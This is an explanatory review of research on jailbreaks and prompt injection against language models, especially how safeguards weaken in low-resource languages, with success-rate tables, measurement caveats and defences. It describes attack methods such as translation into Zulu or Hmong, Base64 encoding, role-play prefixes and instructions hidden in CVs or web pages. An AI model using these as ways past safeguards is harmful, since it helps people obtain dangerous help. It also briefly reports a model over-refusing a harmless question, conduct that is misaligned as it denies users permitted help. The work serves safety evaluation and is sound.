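# Foreign-language and manipulative prompts against language models, and the limits of models as threat detectors

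## What jailbreaks and prompt injections are

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud, and businesses that build products on those models add their own rules. People can often get past both just by rewording a request. They may translate it into another language, or ask for the same thing with a different framing, by flattering the model, claiming an authority they don't have, or making threats.

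Security researchers sort these attacks into two classes. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or its operator (the business that runs the product). Safeguards defend against both, and the term covers anything meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether a developer trains it into the model or an operator adds it around the model.

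### Tokens, system prompts and refusals

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short strings such as a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. The model takes the tokens so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The pick is usually partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. The model can therefore refuse a prompt on one run and answer the same prompt on the next.

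The operator's instructions reach the model in the same way. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the system prompt as a plain-language account of the application's purpose that the developer places before other input. A shop might use it to tell the assistant to handle orders, stay polite and grant no refunds after thirty days. The customer's message follows, then any web pages or documents the product has fetched. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Markers separate the operator's text from the user's, but models don't reliably act on them. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who coined the term "prompt injection", reports that Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models could not keep marked, privileged text apart from untrusted text.

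Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the commands and the field's contents to the database separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely.

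Models learn to refuse harmful requests through safety training, which comes after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of raw internet text, including harmful material. NIST describes the usual next steps, which follow the pattern of OpenAI's InstructGPT. The developer trains the model on a much smaller set of ideal answers. People then compare alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If people prefer refusals when requests are harmful, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

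A refusal is a string of tokens that training has made probable after certain kinds of prompt. The model does not check the request against a list of forbidden subjects, and it still contains the withheld knowledge. An operator can also add a guard model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

### Whose rule, and who gets hurt

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives every instruction a level of authority. Users and the businesses building on the model can override a large set of defaults, but not a smaller set of hard rules. For any attack, one can therefore ask whose rule it breaks and who is harmed.

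A jailbreak breaks a rule set by the model's developer. The attacker is the user, who wants the answer, and the harm mostly falls on people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a fraud. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is again the user, but the rule belongs to the operator, who is typically the one harmed. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is outside the conversation and plants text in a web page, email or file that the model will read on behalf of someone else, who becomes the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced this idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. David C and *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) both use a common example, in which a job applicant writes an instruction to the employer's screening model into a CV. The model then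 reads the untrusted CV together with the employer's trusted prompt.

Three cases test these definitions.

If a user asks in Zulu for help that the model would refuse in English, and the model complies, this is a jailbreak. The user hides nothing and makes no false claim, so the language is the entire attack. "Attack" is a slightly awkward word here, because someone who speaks only Zulu and wants the same forbidden help would type the same prompt. It is a jailbreak whether or not the user chose the language as a trick.

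A user asks a model to summarize a web page that contains a hidden instruction in Japanese. The instruction is an indirect prompt injection, and would be one in English too. It might tell the model to recommend a particular seller. Developers don't train models to refuse such recommendations, so a model with excellent safety training against harmful requests can still fail here. The language may matter in practice, though. Greshake and colleagues found that Microsoft's Bing Chat acted on page text that was invisible to the user, and they warned that manipulation is more dangerous when the user has trouble checking the source, for example because it is in a foreign language.

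*A customer bullies a shop's chatbot into a refund.* This one is less clean. It isn't a jailbreak, since no developer trained the model to refuse refunds; the rule stands in the shop's system prompt. NIST's account of direct prompt injection, in which a user adds instructions that work against more trusted ones, seems to fit, and the shop is the loser. But suppose the system prompt left refunds to the chatbot's judgement. Then the customer overrode no instruction, and what happened is a bad decision under pressure. The class of the attack depends on a text that the customer has never seen. (The customer may also simply be owed the money.)

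Not everyone defines the terms this way. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, a widely used entry in the security foundation's list of risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. It also counts a prompt as direct injection even if it changes the model's behaviour by accident. Willison (2024) argues that the two are different, because prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints this test. An earlier edition of NIST's report classed jailbreaking as prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The 2025 edition puts both under a wider heading, "direct prompting attack", though it still refers in one place to an attacker who injects a jailbreak.

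The disagreement over definitions affects reported success rates. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025), 48 students in Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, mostly in Italian. Some of the nine tasks were to extract harmful information. Others were to break an arbitrary restriction in the system prompt or to make the model reveal a hidden word, which is direct prompt injection under the definitions above, but the study counts all nine tasks as jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations, about 14%, but the arbitrary-restriction task had a success rate of 48%, high enough to skew the totals.

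### Two proposed causes

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails, and most later work starts from their explanation.

They called the first kind of failure "competing objectives." Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists both maximizing helpfulness and minimizing harm as aims. An attacker words the request so that refusing would also mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text that has begun cooperatively. The model's training to be helpful then outweighs its training to refuse.

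Wei and colleagues checked this with 32 harmful prompts drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own adversarial tests. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the unmodified prompts. When the prompts also made certain demands about the style of the answer, the share rose to 25%. When the experimenters kept the form of those demands but reversed their content, the share fell to zero. The effect therefore depended on what the extra text demanded, not merely on its being long or distracting.

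The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can read and act on inputs that it was never taught to refuse. Wei and colleagues tested this with Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining, and it gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded prompts. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 3%, but it was safer only because it mostly couldn't read the encoding, and 91% of its replies were classed as "unclear". Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not fix the problem and might worsen it, since each new ability is another area for safety training to cover.

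Foreign-language prompts can exploit mismatched generalization. A model that has learned some Zulu from the web, but whose safety training was mostly in English, is in roughly the same position as GPT-4 given a prompt in Base64. Wei and colleagues list translation among their examples, but none of the thirty prompts in their main results is a plain translation, so those results don't measure the effect of translation alone. Giarrusso and colleagues also connect mismatched generalization to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

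Framing attacks also fit the competing-objectives explanation, though less neatly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the typical example of a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question, where the model's reason to help outweighs its reason to refuse. Flattery and false authority plausibly work in the same way. But Giarrusso and colleagues class persuasion separately from the attacks they trace to competing objectives, arguing that models absorb patterns of social influence from human dialogue. How well a model resists framing also depends on which kinds its safety training covered. Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which had apparently been trained against harmful role play, refused every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried. It also over-refused, rejecting a harmless question put in the same role-play form. Yet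 for every one of the 32 prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks in the full set succeeded.

This explanation remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could not inspect how GPT-4 or Claude was trained and called their confirmation indirect, and the 2025 taxonomy still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood. The percentages were measured on models from early 2023 and are weak evidence about current ones. The two ideas have lasted better, probably because they lead to different remedies. Wider safety training ought to help with the second cause, while the first comes from the training goals themselves.

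### Attack success rate

Most studies report an attack success rate, also called the jailbreak success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Computing it requires labelling each answer. Wei and colleagues labelled about 5,500 answers by hand, partly because many of them were encoded or garbled. More often, studies use a judge model, which is a language model instructed to decide whether an answer is harmful, or a simple program that looks for particular phrases.

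The reported success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on how replies are labeled. Wei and colleagues used three labels: the model refused, it gave an on-topic answer, or the outcome was unclear. They did not score whether the answer was accurate or useful. They reported 3% success for Base64 prompts on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but counting every reply without a refusal as a success would have given 94%. The same problem arises when a model gives garbled answers in a language it can barely write.

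Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons between published rates are unsound.

A jailbreak's reported success rate depends partly on the number of tries. If a prompt succeeds with probability *p* on a single try, it succeeds at least once in *K* independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per try therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a study that reported 89% success for its own method, using 392 answers per request, and 31% for a rival, using one answer per request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful prompts from another study and gave them to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, without a jailbreak. The original study had reported 31% success on one try. With fifty tries each, at a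 high temperature, 83% of the plain prompts succeeded at least once. The best jailbreak in that study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

Some of the test requests are also harmless. That same set of 160 included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of its ten prompts on political activities, one asked for an answer that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. When a model answers a harmless prompt, the attack success rate rises even though the answer is acceptable.

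The judge's mistakes matter too, and they don't simply cancel out. Let α be the true share of harmful answers. The rate that a study should expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly labels harmful. In a worked example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. One system comes out at 46% and the other at 60%. The figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second. Something like this does happen: Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges often mistook one distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, and rarely made that mistake with other models.

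Their example compares two systems, but the formula also applies to comparisons between languages. If a judge model reads Zulu worse than English, its errors could create an apparent gap between the languages when the safeguards work equally well in both, or hide a real one. A sound comparison between languages therefore needs the same requests, the same number of tries and a separate check of the judge's errors in each language.

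## How well safeguards hold in languages other than English

Researchers have compared models' safeguards across languages since 2023. At first they found a very large gap between English and low-resource languages, which have little text online. For plain requests in the more commonly tested languages, the gap is now small in at least two leading commercial models. It is still wide in smaller open models, which anyone can download and run. An October 2026 test of 78 low-resource languages suggests that the gap is also wide in those languages, even in widely used models.

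### What counts as a low-resource language

Whether a language is low-resource depends on how much text it has, not how many people speak it. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, sort languages by their share of Common Crawl, a web archive that is the main source of pretraining text for most models. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of the archive, a medium-resource language between 0.1% and 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%. By this rule, Chinese and Italian are high-resource, Arabic and Korean are medium-resource, and Swahili and Javanese are low-resource. Bengali is also low-resource, though it has about 285 million native speakers.

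Other researchers classify languages by resource level differently. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, count Bengali as medium-resource and Arabic as high-resource. Comparing two papers' averages for "low-resource languages" therefore requires checking which languages each average includes.

People can move a request out of English by translating all of it, mixing languages within one prompt (code-switching), or transliterating it. Transliteration means writing one language in the script of another, as many people do when they type Hindi in Latin letters. *Minionese*, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, covers all three methods in 18 languages and reports a different pattern of failure for each method. With transliteration, the outcome depended on the script. Mixing languages stayed effective even for the languages with the least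 text.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) review 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. In one of those studies, mixed-language prompts got past the safeguards of GPT-3.5 up to 67% of the time and those of GPT-4 up to 40%. The review also points out that mixing languages is a normal way to talk in much of Africa. An operator who treated it as a sign of attack would block many ordinary users.

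Most of the evidence, though, concerns translation of the whole request.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Yong and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used Google Translate to put them into twelve languages. They gave each version to GPT-4 once, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand with the three labels from *Jailbroken*. Some of their results:

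| Language of the request | Harmful answer | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, isn't in the table. It is the success rate of an attacker who tries each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and who succeeds if any one of the four works. Trying several languages raises the success rate in the same way as repeated tries. If the four languages had failed independently, the combined rate would have been 84%, which is close to the actual 79%. A refusal in Zulu was therefore fairly weak evidence that GPT-4 would also refuse the same request in Scots Gaelic.

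The fair comparison for the 79% is with other groups of four languages. Trying four medium-resource languages worked for 22% of requests, and trying four high-resource languages worked for 11%, so the gap between the groups is large. Yong and colleagues also describe translation as equal or superior to the best-known jailbreaks of the time. That comparison is less fair, because it sets four tries in four languages against one try with an English role-play prompt, which worked for 56% of requests. Zulu alone, at 53%, worked about as often as the role-play prompt.

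GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, even though Hmong looks much safer than Zulu in the first column. Two-thirds of its replies to the Hmong requests were unclear. In these it repeated phrases, wrote nonsense, just named the language, translated the request into English, or misread a word, such as taking a computer script for the script of a play. Among the replies that were clearly either a refusal or an answer, 86% were harmful for Hmong and 76% for Zulu. GPT-4's poor grasp of Hmong limited its harmful answers, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor grasp of Base64 had.

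Yong and colleagues found that many of the harmful answers were coherent and on topic, but less detailed than GPT-4's answers to the English role-play jailbreak. They tested one model with machine-translated prompts, and they say they showed how translation gets past the safeguards but not why.

### Speakers and attackers

Someone who speaks only Bengali may meet weaker safeguards by accident, while an attacker can pick whichever language works. Deng and colleagues measured these two situations separately. They collected 315 harmful English prompts and had native speakers translate them into nine languages, with other native speakers checking a sample. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, is still widely used. To represent accidental cases, they gave the translated prompts to ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 with nothing added. To represent deliberate attacks, they put a popular English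 role-play jailbreak in front of each prompt.

In the accidental case, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of prompts in English, 4.3% in high-resource languages, 11.3% in medium-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource languages. GPT-4's rates were 1.0%, 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Bengali was above the low-resource average for both models, at 28.3% for ChatGPT and 12.7% for GPT-4.

The last figure helps check the result from Yong and colleagues, who got 13.3% for Bengali from the same version of GPT-4, using different requests and machine translation instead of human translators. Bad machine translation therefore probably didn't produce their result, at least in Bengali.

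The word "accidental" can fit even someone who has typed a harmful request. The set includes, for example, a question about hiding self-harm, where the user is the person at risk. ChatGPT handled this question safely in English and Chinese but tended to answer it unsafely in Thai and Swahili. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case with no harmful intent, in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe for people.

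Adding the role-play jailbreak raised the average unsafe rate across the nine languages to 81% for ChatGPT and 41% for GPT-4, compared with 72% and 28% in English. The amount of text available in a language now made little difference. Deng and colleagues suspect that the jailbreak instruction largely determines the outcome, so the language matters less.

They also scored an attacker who tries all nine languages. This attacker got an unsafe answer from GPT-4 for 27% of prompts without the jailbreak and 79.05% with it. By coincidence, Yong and colleagues reported almost the same figure, 79.04%, for a quite different attack that used four languages and no jailbreak. A citation of "79% on GPT-4" therefore needs to specify which attack it refers to.

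To reduce these failures, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT write its own safety examples in many languages, then trained it further on them. Unsafe answers fell by about 6 percentage points in the accidental case, which eliminated more than half of them. They fell by about 21 points in the deliberate case, but the model still failed on about 60% of prompts. The training also made the model somewhat less useful.

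### Newer models, with and without a jailbreak

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, tested six models in ten languages. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, two sizes of Meta's open Llama 3.1 and two of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5. Each model received the 520 AdvBench requests and 200 from HarmBench, a broader set. The requests were given plainly and then with each of two known jailbreaks, one that restates the request in formal logic notation and one that surrounds it with rules and a tuned string of text intended to prevent a refusal.

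These are the shares of HarmBench requests that got an unsafe answer in three of the languages, first plainly and then with the added-text jailbreak:

| Model | English, plain | Bengali, plain | Telugu, plain | English, jailbreak | Bengali, jailbreak | Telugu, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 4.0% | 15.0% | 82.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 16.0% |
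| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 15.5% | 35.5% | 99.5% | 88.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 38.0% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 54.0% | 50.0% | 94.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |

The two commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 8% of plain requests in each of the ten languages. On AdvBench, GPT-4o answered four of the 520 Bengali requests unsafely (0.8%), compared with about 69 of the same requests for GPT-4 in 2023. The labelling differed, since Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. But native Bengali speakers checked a sample of the labels, so much of the drop is probably real. The ten languages included none of the four behind the 79%, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o would do in Zulu or Hmong.

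The open model Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses 6% of the time in English and 54% of the time in Bengali. Claude Sonnet 4, however, was as unsafe in English as in any other language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that English was the least safe language for some other models too.

The jailbreaks changed the order of the languages. Atil and colleagues ranked the languages by safety within each model and averaged the ranks. English was the safest language for plain requests and the least safe for requests in logical notation. Telugu was third from the bottom for plain requests and the safest with either jailbreak. They suggest that models understand high-resource languages better, including the tricks in a jailbreak, while their safety training doesn't keep up. (Lemofouet and colleagues, in their review, summarize the paper as finding low-resource languages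 more vulnerable to both jailbreaks, which is the opposite of this average.)

The average doesn't show how the models differed, though. Both Qwen models and the smaller Llama fit the explanation, but under the added-text jailbreak the commercial models were less safe in other languages than in English. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no unsafe answers in English, but it answered unsafely for 45% of requests in Chinese, 44% in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. A lack of text can't explain the Chinese result. Anthropic more likely trained the model against this kind of jailbreak mainly in English, but nobody outside the company can check this.

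GPT-4o's result in Bengali should worry developers most. The figure was 8% for plain requests and 82% with the jailbreak, so someone who tested only plain requests might have stopped testing at 8%.

Atil and colleagues counted garbled and irrelevant replies as not unsafe. Some of Telugu's apparent safety under a jailbreak may therefore come from models failing, as with Hmong, to follow a complicated prompt in a language they handle less well.

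### Two defences in ten languages

Atil and colleagues then tried two simple defences. In the first, which they call self-verification, they added an instruction asking the model to check whether its own answer is harmful.

The defence worked well on the commercial models. It cut GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers in Bengali from 82% to 25%, and Claude Sonnet 4's in Swahili from 47.5% to zero. On weaker models it sometimes made the rate rise. Qwen2.5 7B's rate went from 11.5% to 27.5% on plain requests in English, and even the larger Llama's went from 47.5% to 84.5% in English under the added-text jailbreak. Atil and colleagues attribute Qwen's failure to its limited ability to follow instructions. Across the experiment, languages that were less safe before the defence tended to remain less safe after it.

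The second defence is a small classifier that reads the finished answer and blocks it if it looks unsafe or garbled. It was trained only on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to plain requests, then tested on all the other answers. On other models' answers to plain requests, the best version caught 89% of the bad answers, but only 55% of the answers it flagged were bad. On answers to the added-text jailbreak, the best version again caught 89% of the bad answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were bad.

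Atil and colleagues conclude that unsafe answers are easier to detect after a jailbreak. Part of the difference may arise because most answers after a successful jailbreak are unsafe, so even a careless flag is usually correct. An equally skilled classifier will raise many more false alarms when most answers are harmless. The share of unsafe answers caught by the classifier they tested hardly depended on the jailbreak. The languages it handled best and worst varied from version to version.

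### One model, from 2% to 83%

Llama 3.1 8B is small and free, so several groups have tested it, and their results don't agree.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, ran a test designed to take about two hours on a laptop. It uses 75 HarmBench requests in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, with a free translation model and a small guard model as the judge. Gaikwad dropped another 25 requests about copyrighted text because they measured ability instead of safety. The tested model can reproduce English song lyrics but can't write fluent ones in Yoruba. It gave no unsafe answers to the 75 requests in English, and 35 unsafe answers to the 375 requests in the other five languages (9.3%).

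Gaikwad reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries if the true rates were equal. His test treats the 375 requests as independent, but they are the same 75 requests in five languages, so chance would probably produce such a gap more often than that. He calls the experiment an existence proof, and it is adequate as one. Most of the failures came from 25 requests that include some background text, where failure rates ranged from 12% in Tagalog to 24% in Swahili and Yoruba. No Yoruba speaker has checked the six answers that produced the Yoruba figure.

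His 9.3% isn't comparable to the 79% from 2023, though he finds the difference consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The 79% is for GPT-4 and an attacker who could choose among four languages, while the 9.3% is an average over single languages for a different model. In the two languages that appear in both studies, the rates are close. Hindi went from 6.5% in the 2023 study to 9.3% in his, and Bengali from 13.3% to 10.7%. GPT-4o's result on AdvBench is better evidence of progress.

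Gaikwad found much lower rates of unsafe answers in Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba than other studies did for the same model. On 50 standard HarmBench requests, he found 8% unsafe answers in Bengali and 4% in Swahili. Atil and colleagues used 200 standard requests from the same benchmark and found 54% in Bengali and 45% in Swahili. The two studies' English rates were close, at 0% for Gaikwad and 6% for Atil and colleagues. In Yoruba, Gaikwad found 2% on the standard requests, while *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports 82.9% on a different set of 572 requests.

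Chance can't explain differences of this size. The translations and the model's settings may have differed, but another obvious possible cause is the small guard model that Gaikwad used as a judge. If it recognized only 15% of harmful Bengali answers, a true rate of 54% would be measured as 8%. Gaikwad says he did not check its errors, and he cites a finding that guard models built around English lose a lot of accuracy on prompts adapted to African languages.

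Llama's reported compliance rate of 82.9%, by contrast, could be too high. The researchers translated its answers back into English before a different guard model classified them, and that model may have misclassified some confused replies as compliance.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a test of six leading models with 400 harmful prompts in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Refusal rates were as high as 69% in English and as low as zero in Yoruba, but few attacks in Yoruba appeared to succeed, because most of the models hadn't understood the prompts. The models can therefore look very safe in Yoruba or not safe at all, depending on how one scores muddled replies. In Nigerian Pidgin, which is much closer to English, up to half of the answers were harmful.

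Governments have had the same problem with judge models. Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint test with counterparts from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, using more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on testing for weapons and hacking risks, summarizes the results. Of the five kinds of harm tested, protection against jailbreaks was consistently the weakest, especially outside English. Judge models also disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text online, so the problem isn't limited to languages with little online text.

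### The bypass rate after a safe English answer

Even with a perfect judge, the measured gap between languages depends on which requests are in the denominator. If a model answers 10 of 100 harmful requests unsafely in English and a different 10 unsafely in language B, the unsafe rate is 10% in both languages, and a table of these rates would show no gap. The bypass rate counts only the 90 requests that the model answered safely in English, because those are the ones an attacker would retry in another language. Ten of them get unsafe answers in language B, so the bypass rate is 10/90, or about 11%.

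If the same 10 requests had failed in both languages, the plain rates would still be 10% and 10%, but the conditional bypass rate would be zero. The plain rate matters for a speaker of language B who never uses English. The conditional rate measures how much an attacker gains by adding the second language.

However, the conditional rate can't by itself show that English is the better-protected language. In the first example, it is also 11% in the other direction, from language B into English. Models also answer partly at random. If a model has a one in ten chance of answering any request unsafely, whatever the language, asking the same requests a second time in English would "bypass" about 10% of the safe answers. A study of bypass rates needs that repeated English run as a baseline.

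*Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), the widest test so far, used a conditional rate of this kind for ten widely deployed models and 78 low-resource languages. Among requests that a model had handled safely in English, average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

These numbers are large, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain them if the models were mostly safe in English. Welo Data, which ran the study, sells data and testing services for AI, so it has some commercial interest in the problem. In a press release on an earlier edition, Welo Data (2026) reported that fewer than 10% of answers on hate and discrimination were unsafe in English, compared with 40–50% in several low-resource languages. It named the Niger-Congo family, which includes Zulu and Yoruba, and the Nilo-Saharan family as the worst affected. According to Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025),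 an automatic grader scored the answers and agreed closely with human experts in validation tests.

Migone found that every model did badly in much the same language families. He warns that machine translation also tends to fail in these languages, so the shared pattern could partly reflect badly translated prompts rather than the languages themselves. The pattern also differed somewhat between models, and those differences remained under all of his controls for translation.

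He also tried to rank the models and couldn't. Using the same answers, he conditioned on English safety in three ways that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. One possible reason is that conditioning leaves each model with a different set of requests. A model that fails on 40 of 100 requests in English is judged only on the 60 that are easiest for it to refuse, while a model that fails on two is judged on nearly all the hard ones. Whatever the cause, a business could not use these bypass rates to choose the safest model for Hausa speakers.

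His figures are far above the 8% or less that Atil and colleagues measured for plain requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The two studies used different languages, requests and measures, so the difference can't be attributed to language alone. Still, the only low-resource languages Atil and colleagues included were Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, which are among those that developers are most likely to test. Safeguards may well be much weaker in languages that nobody tests.

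### Languages and harms that the tests miss

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and tests for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks are nearly all in English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), a survey of almost 300 papers from 2020 to 2024, found a growing research gap between English and other languages, with little attention even to other high-resource languages.

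Nearly all the results above also come from requests written in English and then translated. This keeps the requests the same across languages, which a fair comparison needs, but it misses harms that have no English counterpart. Singapore's government brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for bias in models' responses in their own languages. They drew out over 1,000 stereotypes, many tied to local ideas about region, ethnicity or gender.

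A newer test set takes the same approach to jailbreaks. The telecoms association GSMA and the data-science platform Zindi asked people across Africa to attack models in African languages. About 42,000 tests were submitted and 4,216 were validated, according to tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026). A third of the validated tests are in Swahili, and the rest are in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. The organizers released the tests in July 2026 without scores for any model.

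## Why safeguards differ between languages

Researchers have proposed five main causes for these gaps. A model may have had little safety training in a language, or little pretraining text in it. Its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces for the model to process, may cut the language into too many. The gap may also come from the test, if a translator got the prompts wrong or if a prompt describes a harm that means little in another culture.

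These five causes tend to occur together. A language with little text online usually also has little safety data, a poorly fitting tokenizer and weak machine translation. Almost any of the five could therefore explain the finding that models are less safe in low-resource languages.

### Safety training and pretraining

*LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, gives the usual explanation: safety training favours high-resource languages, and what it teaches carries over unevenly to others. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, made an early attempt to separate the effect of safety training from that of pretraining. They started with Meta's Llama 2 7B before any safety training and measured how often it gave harmful answers in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. Then they tested versions with three kinds of safety training:

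| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| Trained on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

The untrained model was about equally unsafe everywhere. The gap opened because safety training helped much more in the high-resource languages.

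A shortage of safety examples can't fully explain why safeguards are weaker in low-resource languages, because the gap remained when Shen and colleagues trained a model on the same examples translated into every language. Training on a single low-resource language didn't help either. They concluded that the model's pretraining data included too little text in these languages for it to learn from the examples. The reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, picked the better of two answers 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% of the time in low-resource ones, which is about chance.

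Another possible explanation is that bad translations made the Hausa and Igbo training examples useless, since a fairly small translation model produced them. The rates also leave out irrelevant replies, which were the majority of replies for every version except Meta's own in high-resource languages.

Shen and colleagues tested their explanation by giving the same safety examples to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining. The rate of harmful responses in low-resource languages fell from 70.6% to 68.2%, but it fell by the same 2.4 points in high-resource languages, so the gap didn't shrink.

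*All Languages Matter* (2023) offers some further evidence that pretraining plays a role. Llama 2's chat version was less safe in English than Vicuna, a chatbot built on the first Llama, but safer in other languages. The paper attributes this advantage in other languages to Llama 2's stronger underlying model. Most studies that Lemofouet and colleagues review also attribute weaker safeguards in some languages to pretraining.

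More safety training can still help. Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on safety examples in many languages, which more than halved its unsafe answers to plain requests. ChatGPT was a much stronger model than Llama 2 7B, so safety examples may start to work once a model handles a language well enough.

### A formula that separates the causes

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to measure several causes at once. The Stanford group tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. They ran most models at four randomness settings, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses as safe or unsafe. On a sample, its labels matched one human evaluator's 93% of the time and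 another's 97% of the time.

The analysis uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. Here the test-taker is a model configuration, the question is a harmful request, and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

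- θ, the configuration's general ability to answer safely
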